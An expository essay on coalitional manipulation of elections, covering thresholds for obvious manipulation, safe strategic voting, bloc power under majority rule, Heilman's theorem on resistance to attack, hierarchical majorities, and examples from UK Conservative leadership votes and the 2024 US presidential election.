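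The obvious lie can backfire. If the other two both vote for C, the coalition's third member gives up a victory for their favourite by lying. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, use a test that excludes such cases. A lie passes only if it never leads to a worse winner than honesty would and sometimes leads to a better one. They show that under many common rules, no lie passes this test for a voter with no information about the other ballots.

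Now suppose the coalition has only two members, who both rank C, B, A. If the other three vote for A, A and B, honest voting elects A on the tie-break, and the pair can elect B by switching to B. But if the other three vote for A, B and C, honest voting elects C, and the same switch replaces the pair's favourite with their second choice. The pair can therefore manipulate the first election only if they know how the others will vote.

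### Why the threshold is about half

The same reasoning applies to any rule that satisfies the *majority criterion*, which requires a candidate to win if more than half of the voters rank that candidate first. Plurality, instant-runoff and all Condorcet rules satisfy it, but Borda in general does not.

If a coalition has fewer than half of the voters, the others are a strict majority and can elect any candidate by all ranking that candidate first. Every candidate can therefore win whether or not the coalition lies. Neither condition can hold, because lying doesn't remove a bad outcome or add a better one.

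To show that a bare majority can be enough, Arribillaga and colleagues divide the electorate into three groups, each with fewer than half of the voters. The groups rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If A wins, the second and third groups both prefer C to A, and together they form a majority that could have elected C by ranking C first. A was a possible outcome of their honest ballots, but ranking C first would have guaranteed C however the others voted. The same argument works if B or C wins. If the two groups together exceed a bare majority, a bare majority of their members can do the same thing.

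Under every rule of this kind, the smallest coalition that can have an obvious manipulation therefore has (n + 1)/2 members when the number of voters n is odd, and either n/2 or n/2 + 1 when n is even. Under plurality with an even n, it has n/2 members, because half of the voters can be enough if the tie-break favours them.

The one exception is an election with four voters and three candidates. Four voters can only be split into groups of two, one and one, and the two single voters are not a majority. In this case, no coalition of any size has an obvious manipulation under Borda's rule or any other scoring rule (1, λ, 0) with λ at least 1/2 and less than 2/3.

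The threshold can be lower for rules that let smaller groups block a result. Suppose a club with at least two applicants admits anyone approved by two thirds of its members, and the members may have any preferences over the possible sets of newcomers. Just over a third of the members can then keep an applicant out, and some coalitions of that size have an obvious manipulation. If admission has to be unanimous, even a single member can have an obvious manipulation.

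### One voter decides unless all the others agree

Some rules protect against much larger coalitions. Suppose one designated voter's favourite wins unless all the other voters agree on a different favourite, who then wins. Under this rule, no coalition of up to n − 2 voters has an obvious manipulation.

If the designated voter is outside the coalition, so is at least one other voter. The outsiders can elect any candidate by all voting for that candidate, because the coalition is too small to override the designated voter on its own. The coalition therefore can't rule anyone out.

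If the designated voter is in the coalition, at most two candidates can win under honest voting: the designated voter's favourite and, if there is one, a candidate whom all the other members rank first. (A designated voter acting alone can't rule anyone out, since all the others might agree on someone else.) The first condition fails because each possible winner is some member's favourite, and that member can't prefer every alternative. The second fails because the designated voter's favourite could already win, and nothing is better for that voter.

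A coalition of n − 1 voters can manipulate the rule. Suppose everyone except the designated voter ranks A last, and they are divided between B and C. If they vote honestly, A wins whenever the designated voter chooses A, but if they all vote for B, A can't win. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that no efficient rule that considers only first choices can resist coalitions of more than n − 2 voters, unless it is a dictatorship.

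In an electorate of 100,000, this rule protects against obvious manipulation by 99,998 voters, compared with 49,999 under plurality. But it gives one person nearly all the power, and it does not protect against a single voter who knows how the others will vote. Suppose the designated voter chooses A, 99,998 others choose B, and the last voter ranks C first, B second and A third. The last voter can change the winner from A to B by voting for B.

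### Three voters or 50,000

Three voters could manipulate the earlier instant-runoff election with 100,000 voters, but only because they knew how the others would vote. A coalition of fewer than 50,000 voters that knows nothing about the other ballots has no obvious manipulation. A coalition of exactly 50,000 can have one if ties are broken alphabetically. Suppose its members all rank C, A, B. If they vote honestly and everyone else ranks B first, B and C tie in the final and B wins on the tie-break. If they all rank A first instead, A wins however the others vote.

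The coalition needs 50,000 members rather than three only because it does not know how the others will vote. But knowing nothing is as extreme an assumption as knowing every ballot. The threshold of half the voters shows what a coalition can achieve by size alone, and one with partial information may need far fewer members.

### Finding partners and agreeing on a plan

A coalition also has to form and hold together, whatever its members know about the other votes. In *Coalitional Voting Manipulation*, Bachrach, Elkind and Faliszewski object that the usual models don't explain how a coalition forms or decides what to do. They study voters who can pay one another to take part, and ask whether such an agreement is stable or whether some members would do better by leaving and acting on their own.

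Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, show that two voters can have trouble agreeing even if they know every ballot. Suppose four voters rank A-B-C, B-A-C, C-A-B and C-B-A under plurality, with alphabetical tie-breaking. C wins with two votes. The first voter can elect B by voting for B, and the second can elect A by voting for A. Each would rather the other switched, because that would elect their own favorite, but if both switch, C still wins.

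Voters with identical preferences have no such conflict, but if the wrong number of them cast a strategic vote, it can still produce a worse winner than honest voting. Slinko and White call such a vote *unsafe*. In one of their Borda elections, 94 voters give A 96 points, B 99 and C 87. Seventeen voters rank A, B, C, and each who submits A, C, B instead takes a point from B and gives one to C. A wins if four to eight of them do this, but C, their last choice, wins if ten or more do. The three-voter plan under instant-runoff is also unsafe, because too many extra participants would elect C.

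Manipulation can also backfire because the group is too small. In one Borda election with 41 voters and five candidates, C wins if everyone votes honestly. If eight or more of the voters whose true ranking is A, B, C, D, E submit B, A, D, C, E instead, they elect their second choice, B. If only two to six of them do this, they elect their last choice, E.

These risks do not rule out manipulation. Slinko and White prove that with at least three candidates, any non-dictatorial rule that allows every candidate to win has some election in which a single voter can gain by a safe lie. They define "safe" on the assumption that voters with other preferences remain honest.

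Under plurality, abandoning a hopeless candidate for a second choice is often safe. Slinko and White give the example of Florida in the 2000 US presidential election, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes and 97,488 people voted for Ralph Nader. If 538 Nader voters who preferred Gore to Bush (about 0.6% of Nader's voters there) had switched to Gore, he would have won the state, and additional switchers would have done no harm.

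### What polls reveal

Polls give voters some of the missing information, and in small electorates this can be enough to give a group a reason to lie. In *Information, interaction and manipulation in voting*, Veselova (2023) considered elections with three candidates and 3 to 15 voters. An accurate poll published only a summary of everyone's preferences, such as the candidates' scores, their ranking or the winner. Veselova counted a group of like-minded voters as having an incentive to lie if, given the poll, the lie could help them and could not hurt them. The probability that some group had such an incentive was often close to 1. Under Borda and veto, however, groups had an incentive less often than individuals did with some kinds of poll.

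Instant-runoff seems to be harder than Borda to manipulate using only poll information. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters, given information such as first-choice totals or head-to-head margins. The networks learned to manipulate Borda but had little success with instant-runoff, even though a single voter who knew all the ballots could often have manipulated it. This suggests that the summaries omit details needed to manipulate instant-runoff, though the experiment did not test coalitions.

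The Journal of Politics blog's *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there* describes a similar result for electorates based on 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents. When voters could predict the result precisely and everyone else voted honestly, more voters could gain from strategic voting under instant-runoff than under plurality, though they gained less on average. As their predictions became less precise, the opportunities to gain under instant-runoff tended to disappear.

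However, limited information doesn't necessarily make people vote sincerely. In a laboratory experiment, Dellis and Kröger (2024) found that instant-runoff's complexity made strategic voting harder, but that voters tended to use a rule of thumb instead of voting sincerely.

### What published counts reveal

A vote count is much more precise than a poll, but it is usually published only after voting ends. In 104 of the 106 single-winner elections in *Simpler Than You Think*, the order of elimination matched the ranking of candidates by how many extra ballots they would have needed to win, at least for additions of less than 20% of the vote. The round-by-round totals would therefore have been a good guide to which candidates were close to winning, if voters had seen them before voting.

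When British Conservative MPs choose finalists for party leader, they see the results of each round before voting in the next. According to the House of Commons Library, they usually eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and vote again until two remain, and the party's members then choose between those two. This resembles instant-runoff, except that MPs can change their votes after each count.

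In the MPs' leadership vote on 8 October 2024, James Cleverly led with 39 votes, followed by Robert Jenrick with 31 and Kemi Badenoch with 30. Tom Tugendhat was eliminated with 20. With 120 MPs voting, Cleverly needed two more votes in the next round to reach 41 and guarantee a place in the final. Schlicht reports in *Cleverly out, Jenrick v Badenoch confirmed, after shock leadership vote* that he lost two instead. Badenoch finished with 42, Jenrick with 41 and Cleverly with 37.

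Jeffery, in *Conservative leadership contest*, blames uncoordinated tactical voting by Cleverly's supporters, who wanted to keep out the stronger of his two rivals. If so, too many of them voted tactically. Three FM reported that Cleverly's team denied organising any such scheme. Maddox (2024), in *How Jenrick's team tricked five Cleverly supporters*, attributes the result to Jenrick's campaign, which targeted Cleverly supporters who disliked Badenoch. MPs vote in secret, so it is hard to know which account is right.

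A similar tactic may have worked in 2019. In the last round of voting among MPs, Boris Johnson received 160 votes, Jeremy Hunt 77 and Michael Gove 75, so Gove was eliminated by two votes (DW, *Johnson and Hunt to face off in British PM race*, 2019). The New Statesman described newspaper reports that Johnson's ally Gavin Williamson had encouraged tactical voting against Gove. It also noted that Johnson had gained only three votes, although five supporters of a candidate who had just dropped out had publicly switched to him.

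If at least three of Johnson's supporters voted for Hunt, that was enough to eliminate Gove. Three is about 1% of the 312 votes. Their votes for Hunt would count as manipulation in the strict sense only if Gove would otherwise have become leader, which nobody knows. Johnson's supporters had two advantages over Cleverly's. They reportedly had an organiser, and Johnson had dozens of votes to spare, so they could misjudge the number without putting him at risk.

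## Majority rule between two candidates: no one gains by lying, yet few votes decide

When only two candidates are running, people who prefer B can do no better than to vote for B, however others vote. Majority rule is therefore immune to manipulation by coalitions of any size. But a small group still has a lot of influence when the vote is close, and someone who buys or captures its ballots can use that influence.

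### Why lying never pays

Suppose the number of voters is odd, so there are no ties, and A wins an honest vote. A coalition could gain only by electing B, so all its members must prefer B. But they already voted for B in the honest vote, and switching to A would only increase A's lead. No coalition can gain by lying, so majority rule is group strategy-proof.

Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, call this argument the folk theorem and give it in a more general form. With any number of candidates, a coalition cannot replace a Condorcet winner with another Condorcet winner whom all its members prefer, because its members already rank that candidate higher on their honest ballots. The argument fails if the false ballots leave no Condorcet winner. In the earlier example, the 18,501 voters who could manipulate Condorcet-IRV had to create this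 situation by eliminating B's majority over C. With two candidates and an odd number of voters, there is always a Condorcet winner, so the argument holds.

Voters also can't gain by lying under other two-candidate rules, including dictatorships and rules that require two thirds of the vote to elect A. But *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* shows that if the number of voters is odd, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule that treats all voters alike and both candidates alike.

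This assumes that nobody is indifferent between the candidates. Suppose two of five voters prefer A, one prefers B, and the other two are indifferent and abstain. A wins by two votes to one. If B's supporter persuades the abstainers to vote for B, B wins by three to two. One member of this coalition gains and the others lose nothing. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, distinguish protection against such coalitions from protection against those in which every member gains. Majority rule protects only against coalitions in which every member gains.

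Manjunath (2012), in *Group strategy-proofness and voting between two alternatives*, proves that the only rules that provide both are constant rules, which ignore the ballots, and "consensus" rules, under which one designated candidate wins if even one voter prefers that candidate. Under almost any two-candidate rule, indifferent voters can therefore help others elect their candidate by misreporting their own preferences, and voters who do care can be bribed to do the same.

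### A bloc of 1,000 in a million

Suppose 1,000,001 people vote, each choosing A or B by a fair coin flip (the Impartial Culture model with two candidates). A group needs 500,001 members to guarantee that B wins, since the other 500,000 might all vote for A.

Now suppose someone controls the votes of 1,000 people, chosen before anyone knows how they would have voted, and the bloc votes last. The other 999,001 voters have given one candidate a lead. If that lead is below 1,000 votes, the bloc can elect whichever candidate it likes; otherwise it can't change the result.

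Each of the other voters moves A's lead up or down by one, so the lead has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √999,001, or about 1,000. A normally distributed quantity falls within one standard deviation of its mean about 68% of the time. The bloc therefore decides about 68% of elections, although it contains only 0.1% of the voters.

The next table gives the same calculation for other sizes. Its last column shows how often B wins if the whole bloc always votes for B.

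| Size of the bloc | Elections the bloc decides | Elections B wins with the bloc's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 50.04% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| 100 | 8% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The figure for one voter matches a formula in *Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2020). In a large electorate, one voter's chance of deciding the result under majority rule is about √(2/π)/√n, or 0.8/√n. That is about 1 in 1,250 for a million voters and 1 in 12,500 for 100 million.

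If a buyer only wants B to win, buying the 1,000 votes raises B's chance from 50% to 84%. The purchase therefore changes the result in about 34% of elections, half of the 68% that the bloc can decide. The bloc can vote for B at any point, without knowing how anyone else votes. Voting last would let the bloc's owner know whether its votes can change the result, and the owner could then sell them to either side.

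None of this is manipulation. About 500 of the 1,000 members would have voted for B without being paid, and the other 500 helped defeat the candidate they prefer. The money may well leave them better off, but manipulation is defined by comparing only the winners.

### When the voters lean

As under plurality, the bloc's power depends on the electorate being almost perfectly balanced. If each of the other voters chooses A with probability 51% instead of 50%, A's expected lead among them is about 20,000 votes, while the standard deviation is still about 1,000. A lead below 1,000 would be 19 standard deviations below the average, which practically never happens. A bloc would need roughly 20,000 members, or 2% of the electorate, to decide about half of such elections.

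Even smaller leans toward A affect how often the bloc of 1,000 decides the election. If each of the other voters votes for A with probability 50.05%, the bloc decides about 48% of elections. At 50.1% this falls to 16%, and at 50.2% to about 0.1%.

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. In the version Mossel gives, each voter independently chooses the better candidate with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The probability that the majority chooses that candidate then rises with each extra pair of voters and tends to 1. Condorcet used this to argue for letting more people take part in decisions. It also means that, for any fixed p above one half, a bloc of √n voters loses its power as n grows.

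Real elections are less evenly balanced than coin flips, so the coin-flip model exaggerates how often large elections are close. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the model on election results from the United States and Europe and rejected it. They found that with n voters, the chance that a single vote is decisive falls roughly as 1/n, rather than 1/√n as the model predicts.

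In the simplest alternative that Gelman and colleagues discuss, voters still choose independently, but the probability that each votes for A varies between elections, for example around a mean of 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A's lead in a million-voter election then has a standard deviation of about 100,000 votes, and the bloc of 1,000 decides only about 0.8% of elections. Gelman and colleagues consider even this model too crude for real elections, but it illustrates how much the 68% figure depends on treating votes as fair coin flips.

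### An attacker who chooses the ballots

So far the bloc's membership has been fixed in advance. A more powerful attacker sees all 1,000,001 ballots and then picks which ones to change. This could be someone with access to the counting software, or a briber who knows how everyone will vote.

An attacker who can choose which ballots to change picks only those cast for the opposing candidate, so each change closes the gap by two. If A leads by 999 votes, 500 changes are enough to elect B. The lead is below 1,000 in about 68% of elections, so 500 chosen changes succeed about as often as a fixed bloc of 1,000 voters. The fixed bloc also changes only about 500 ballots, because the other half of its members already vote for the candidate it wants.

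If one million voters each pick one of two candidates by a fair coin flip, an attacker who can choose which ballots to change needs to change about 400 on average, or 0.04% of the total, to overturn the result. If the electorate leans 51 to 49, the number rises to about 10,000.

Mossel and colleagues make the same distinction for elections with more candidates, and connect the attacker who chooses which voters to control with bribery and the margin of victory. The distinction matters because the best defence against one attacker may work poorly against the other.

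### Heilman's theorem

A different rule might make the choosing attacker's job harder. A rule that always elects A would make it impossible, but only by ignoring the voters. To exclude such rules, Heilman considers *balanced* rules, under which each candidate wins exactly half of all possible elections. Majority rule is balanced when the number of voters is odd. A dictatorship is also balanced, but it is as fragile as a rule can be, because changing the dictator's ballot always changes the winner.

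Heilman proves that when the number of voters n is odd, among all balanced rules, majority rule has the fewest elections that an attacker can overturn by changing at most t ballots. This holds for every t from 1 to n. Heilman credits the argument to Daniel Kane.

The proof turns elections into geometry. With three voters there are eight possible elections, which we can place at the corners of a cube so that an edge joins two elections if they differ in one ballot. Stand the cube on one corner. From top to bottom, the corners are

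- AAA;
- AAB, ABA and BAA;
- ABB, BAB and BBA;
- BBB.

AAA connects to the three corners just below it. Each of those corners connects up to AAA and down to two corners in the next row. The lower half mirrors the upper half.

A voting rule labels each corner of the cube with a winner. An attacker can overturn an election by changing one ballot if an edge joins its corner to one with a different winner. Under majority rule, A wins the top four corners and B the bottom four. Only AAA and BBB are safe, because all their neighbours have the same winner. The attacker can overturn the other six. Under a dictatorship, A wins one face and B wins the opposite face. Every corner has an edge to the opposite face, so the attacker can overturn all eight.

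Under any balanced rule, one changed ballot can overturn at least six of the eight elections. A corner is safe for A only if A wins that corner and its three neighbours. Those are all four of A's corners, so A can have at most one safe corner. The same is true of B, so at least six corners are unsafe.

### From the cube to a million voters

With n voters there are 2ⁿ elections, which form the corners of an n-dimensional hypercube. The same reasoning works, but it relies on a theorem that Lawrence Harper published in 1966. The neighbourhood of a set of corners is the set plus every corner one step away from it. Harper proved that, among all sets of a given size, the neighbourhood is smallest for a set built outward from one corner, adding first the corners one step away, then those two steps away, and so on. If the last layer is only partly full, its corners must be added in a particular order.

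When n is odd, the elections that A wins under majority rule form such a set. They are the unanimous vote for A and every election that differs from it in at most (n − 1)/2 ballots, so no layer is partly filled. They make up exactly half of the hypercube.

The proof then has three steps.

1. Take any balanced rule, and let S be the set of elections that A wins. It has the same size as the corresponding set M under majority rule, so by Harper's theorem the neighbourhood of S is at least as large as that of M. Subtracting the original sets leaves the elections that B wins but that one changed ballot would give to A. There are at least as many of these under the other rule as under majority.
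2. The neighbourhood of M is M with one more full layer, so Harper's theorem applies again. Repeating the step t times shows that at least as many elections lie within t changes of S as lie within t changes of M.
3. The same argument applies to the elections that B wins. Adding the two results gives the total number that the attacker can overturn.

Since majority is the best balanced rule for every t, it also makes the attacker change the most ballots on average. Hechler and colleagues describe it as the only rule that achieves the minimum when n is odd, which is true if we ignore rules that differ from majority only by counting some people's ballots backwards. The uniqueness follows from a known fact, recorded by Räty (2018) in *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem*, that when the outer layer is full, no differently shaped set of the same size has as small a neighbourhood.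 Heilman adds that a rule nearly as resistant as majority must be nearly the same as majority.

Hechler and colleagues extended the theorem to even electorates, where a majority vote can end in a tie. One rule that achieves the minimum ignores one voter and takes the majority of the rest. With four voters, an attacker who changes one ballot can overturn 12 of the 16 elections under this rule. Letting that voter break ties instead raises the number to 14, although it seems more natural. The best rule is no longer unique. Räty's sets give another four-voter rule under which the attacker can overturn 12 elections, but a candidate can then lose with three votes out of four.

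It is not known whether the same holds for plurality with three or more candidates. A similar proof might need a version of Harper's theorem for several sets at once, and Heilman is unsure whether such a version can be proved.

### Why balanced rules cannot escape the square root

Heilman's theorem implies that the figures for majority rule are lower limits for every balanced rule. With 1,000,001 voters, an attacker who can change any 500 ballots can overturn at least 68% of all possible elections. With 1,000 changes, the figure is at least 95%. The number of changes needed to overturn a given percentage of elections grows only like √n, so the fraction of ballots that must change tends to zero as the number of voters n grows, as it did for plurality with three or more candidates under Impartial Culture.

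Giving up balance makes a rule harder to overturn, but it also favors one candidate. Suppose A needs 501,001 votes to win, 1,000 more than a bare majority. An attacker who can change 500 votes can now overturn only about 16% of coin-flip elections. But A wins just 2.3% of them, so the rule is safer mainly because B nearly always wins. Heilman also proves a version of the theorem for unbalanced rules, showing that among rules that give A the same number of winning elections, the one that sets a threshold for A's vote is the hardest to overturn.

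The square root remains as long as both candidates have a real chance. Mossel and colleagues prove this with an argument that covers any rule and any fixed number of candidates. Let D be the smallest number of ballots that must change for A to win.

- Changing one ballot changes D by at most one. When voters choose independently, a quantity with this property rarely strays from its average by more than a few multiples of √n.
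- If A wins with probability at least ε, then D is zero at least that often. So zero can't be far from the average, and the average itself must be at most about √(ln(2/ε)) × √n.
- D is therefore rarely more than a few multiples of √n.

For the rule under which A wins 2.3% of elections, this bound guarantees that about 3,340 changes are enough to elect A at least 95% of the time. The bound is loose, since the true figure is about 1,820, but applying it requires no information about the rule except A's chance of winning.

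### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for a fixed bloc

An attacker who chooses which ballots to alter can pick different people in different elections. Heilman's theorem guarantees that in most elections, altering some small set of ballots would change the winner, but not that the same 500 or 1,000 people could always do it.

Under majority rule this makes little difference, because only the totals count. If the attacker needs to turn 400 A votes into B votes, any 400 of A's voters are enough, and a fixed bloc of 1,000 almost certainly contains that many. Mossel and colleagues use the same reasoning to go from chosen ballots to a fixed coalition, which is why their theorem about fixed coalitions requires a rule that treats all voters alike.

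If a rule treats voters differently, the ballots that matter may belong to people outside the bloc. In the extreme case of dictatorship, an attacker who chooses which voters to control needs only the dictator's ballot to overturn any election. But a bloc of 1,000 people picked at random has only a 0.1% chance of including the dictator, and without the dictator even a million voters can't change the result. Majority rule is therefore far better than dictatorship at resisting an attacker who chooses the voters, but far worse at resisting a randomly selected bloc.

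Under a dictatorship, an attacker who knows the rule can control the outcome by bribing the dictator. A good defence would have to leave every small bloc weak. Heilman's theorem doesn't rule this out, and some balanced rules built from small blocs resist fixed blocs better than majority rule does.

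## Majorities of majorities: where the coalition sits matters more than its size

Under majority rule, any 500,001 of 1,000,001 voters can force the result. Once voters are divided into districts, far fewer can force it if they live in the right places.

Suppose there are 1,001 districts with 1,001 voters each, or about a million voters. Each district chooses A or B by majority, and the candidate who wins more districts wins the election. A coalition with 501 members in each of 501 districts can elect either candidate, because the other voters can win at most 500 districts. That coalition has 501 × 501 = 251,001 voters, just over a quarter of the electorate. No smaller coalition can force the result, because that requires a majority in at least 501 districts.

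As under simple majority rule, nobody gains by lying, because a vote for A never helps B win a district.

*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which voters 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 form three counties. Voters 1 to 5 choose A and voters 6 to 9 choose B, so A wins the first two counties and the election. If voters 5 and 9 swap ballots, A still has five of the nine votes, but B wins the second and third counties and therefore the election.

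Even so, no voter in this example has a special position. Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule *equitable* if, for any two voters, we can rearrange the whole electorate so that the first takes the second's place without changing any result. With equal counties, we can swap two voters within a county or swap two whole counties. A dictatorship fails the test because nobody else can take the dictator's place.

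Although the rule treats individual voters alike, it does not treat all coalitions of the same size alike. Two voters in the same three-voter county control it, while two voters in different counties control neither county. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that if a rule gives every group of six voters the same role, no coalition of less than half the electorate can force a result.

Unequal districts can let an even smaller coalition control the result. If 1,000 voters form three districts, two with one voter each and one with 998, the two lone voters can force the result. People seldom move house to win an election, but whoever draws the boundaries can change which voters share a district. This is gerrymandering, and it requires information about how people in each area are likely to vote.

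### Ten levels of three

Adding levels makes the smallest successful coalition an even smaller share of the voters. Suppose voters form groups of three, those groups combine in threes, and this continues for ten levels, with the majority of each group's three parts deciding its choice. There are then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 voters.

A coalition needs two of the top group's three parts to control it, two of the three parts within each of those, and so on down to individual voters. The number of parts it needs doubles at each of the ten levels, so it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 voters, or 1.7% of the electorate. These 1,024 can elect whichever candidate they like, however the other 58,025 people vote.

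With h levels there are n = 3ʰ voters, and a coalition of 2ʰ is enough. Since 2 is about 3 to the power 0.63, 2ʰ is about n^0.63. The coalition's share of the electorate is (2/3)ʰ, which tends to zero as h grows.

The same 59,049 voters can be arranged in other ways:

| Arrangement | Smallest coalition that can force the result | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| One simple majority | 29,525 | 50.0% |
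| Two levels, in groups of 243 | 14,884 | 25.2% |
| Five levels, in groups of nine | 3,125 | 5.3% |
| Ten levels, in groups of three | 1,024 | 1.7% |

Bartholdi and colleagues prove that groups of three are the extreme case. No other equitable hierarchy of majorities lets a coalition smaller than n^0.63 force the result. A coalition needs five members to control a single group of nine, but only four if the nine form three groups of three. (Other kinds of equitable rule can need fewer, though never fewer than √n, which is 243 here.)

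### A scattered 40%

These figures apply when the coalition can choose where its members sit. Suppose instead that each of the 59,049 voters joins independently with probability 40%. The coalition then has about 23,600 members, 23 times as many as the 1,024.

Let p be the chance that the coalition controls any one part of a group. It controls the whole group if it has all three parts, which has probability p³, or exactly two, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is

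3p² − 2p³.

The parts have no voters in common, so they are independent, and we can apply the formula again at each level.

| Level | Chance that the coalition controls a group |
|---|---|
| Single voter | 40% |
| 1 | 35.2% |
| 2 | 28.4% |
| 3 | 19.7% |
| 4 | 10.1% |
| 5 | 2.8% |
| 6 | 0.24% |
| 7 | 0.0017% |
| 10 | about 10⁻³³% |

A scattered 40% therefore has practically no chance of being able to force the result.

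The same thing happens from any starting point below one half, while above one half the chance rises towards 100%. *Volatility of Boolean functions* (2015) shows that each level multiplies the distance from one half by about 3/2 when that distance is small. After ten levels, a scattered coalition of 49% can force the result about 7.5% of the time, and a scattered coalition of 51% can do so about 92.5% of the time.

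The same contrast appears in a two-tier vote with 1,001 districts of 1,001 voters. A coalition of 40% of voters, scattered at random, averages about 400 members per district, with a standard deviation of 15.5, so it would almost certainly fail to reach the 501 needed for a majority in any district. A coalition of about 25% can force the result if it has 501 members in each of 501 districts.

### Why 1.7% can do what 40% cannot

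The 1.7% figure means that at least one coalition of that size can force the result. The 40% calculation describes a typical coalition whose members are scattered at random. Both are true because almost no coalition of 1,024 has its members in the right places.

The well-placed coalition has exactly two members in each bottom group it needs and none elsewhere, so no member is wasted. A scattered coalition of 40% of voters has a lone member in 43% of the bottom groups, where the other two voters can outvote that person. About 36% of its members are alone in this way. Another 5% are surplus because they are the third member of a group that two could control. The scattered coalition controls only 35% of the bottom groups, and similar waste occurs at every level above.

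Many placements let a small coalition control the result, but they become a tiny fraction of all possible placements as the electorate grows. Galam (2017), in *Geometric Vulnerability of Democratic Institutions Against Lobbying*, counts 27 successful ways to place four members among nine voters, and 2,187 ways to place eight among 27. There are 126 ways to choose four voters from nine, so a random choice succeeds 21% of the time. For eight voters out of 27, it succeeds about once in 1,015 attempts. For 1,024 out of 59,049, the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁷⁵⁴.

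Galam, a physicist who studies politics, proposed electing a president through a pyramid of this kind, with people drawn at random to fill the bottom groups. With enough levels, the side with majority support would nearly always win. But a lobby that could choose where its members sit would need very few members to win. Galam argues that nobody could detect such a plan because even four levels allow 14,348,907 possible placements. This seems too pessimistic. A list of the lobby's members would be hard to get, but anyone who had one could check whether the lobby controls the result by working up the pyramid one level at a time.

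Random assignment is a good defence if it happens after the coalition has formed and nobody can tamper with it. Random scattering matters more here than the number of supporters on each side. Mossel presents a theorem covering every monotone rule that treats the two candidates alike and gives all voters the same role, except simple majority. Under any such rule, votes can be correlated so that each voter is more likely than not to choose A, yet A always loses.

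In the nine-voter example, if we pick one of the 27 successful placements at random and have those four people vote for B and the other five for A, each voter chooses A with probability 5/9, but B always wins. Real voters' choices aren't independent either, since neighbours often vote alike.

### Influence without the power to force

The scattered coalition can still sway many elections. Suppose its members, 40% of the electorate, all vote for B and everyone else tosses a fair coin. About 70% of voters then choose B, the coalition's 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, so B almost surely wins. But the coalition can't force this result, since the other 60% could all vote for A.

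A much smaller scattered coalition can also decide about 79% of elections in such an electorate if each voter joins it with probability 1.7%, for an average of 1,024 members. Under simple majority, a bloc of 1,024 among 59,049 voters could decide more than 99.99%. Repeated majorities are therefore somewhat safer than simple majority against a scattered bloc of this size, but a well-placed bloc of the same size can always decide the outcome.

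### The 2024 US presidential election

US presidential elections also have two tiers. Voters in each state choose electors, and nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes there. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win. The National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results* lists 312 for Donald Trump and 226 for Kamala Harris.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2024 Election by the Numbers* (2024), Trump received 77,284,118 votes and Harris 74,999,166. Trump's national lead was 2,284,952 votes, or 1.5% of the 156 million cast. Harris needed another 44 electoral votes to win, the combined total of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

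| State | Electoral votes | Trump's lead | Votes that would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 120,226 | 60,114 |
| Michigan | 15 | 80,103 | 40,052 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 29,397 | 14,699 |
| Total | 44 | 229,726 | 114,865 |

If 114,865 people in these states, 0.07% of the national electorate, had voted for Harris instead of Trump, she would have won. If the national popular vote had decided the election, about 1,142,000 voters would have had to switch, ten times as many.

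The 114,865 voters are a much smaller share of the electorate than the quarter needed in the two-tier model, but they could only have swayed the election. To force the result, a coalition would need a majority of the voters in enough states to reach 270 electoral votes, which means tens of millions of people.

These voters would not have gained either, assuming they preferred Trump. With more than two candidates, though, supporters of minor candidates can gain by voting strategically. The American Presidency Project lists 111,017 votes for other candidates in Michigan and 57,063 in Wisconsin, more than Trump's lead in each state. If enough of these voters preferred Harris to Trump, they could have changed the winner in both states by voting for her. Harris would still have been 19 electoral votes short, and the counts don't show which of the two these voters preferred.

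The states also differ in size and weight, unlike the districts in the model. Florida cast about 363,000 votes for each of its electoral votes, and Wyoming about 90,000. Maine and Nebraska can split their electoral votes between candidates. These differences affect which votes matter. Trump's lead was smaller in Georgia (115,100) than in Pennsylvania, but Georgia has only 16 electoral votes. If Harris had won Michigan, Wisconsin and Georgia instead of Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, she would have had only 267 electoral votes.

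The national lead is a poor guide to how many votes could change the result. In 2020, Joe Biden led Trump by about 7 million votes nationally, three times Trump's lead in 2024. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations calculates that about 65,000 more votes in the right places would have given Trump the election, compared with about 230,000 for Harris in 2024. (These are added votes. Just over half as many would be enough if they switched from the winner.)

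The most important difference is that nobody knew in advance which votes would be decisive. In the ten-level model, the 1,024 voters can find their places from a list of the groups before anyone votes. In a presidential election, polls and past results suggest which states will be close, but only the count reveals where the decisive votes were and how many were needed. The votes Trump needed in 2020 were in Arizona, Georgia, Wisconsin and Nebraska's second congressional district. A plan to win those same places for Harris in 2024 would have failed even if it had won all four, because she won the Nebraska district anyway and the three states would have brought her total to only 263 electoral votes.

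## Rules built from small blocs, and the limit on every two-candidate rule

Dividing voters into blocs can also make each individual weaker than under majority rule. The best-known example is a two-candidate rule called *tribes*, which Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial devised in the 1980s. It divides voters into blocs of equal size. "Yes" wins if at least one bloc votes for it unanimously, and otherwise "no" wins. In Mossel's description, the tribes go to war if every member of at least one tribe wants to fight.

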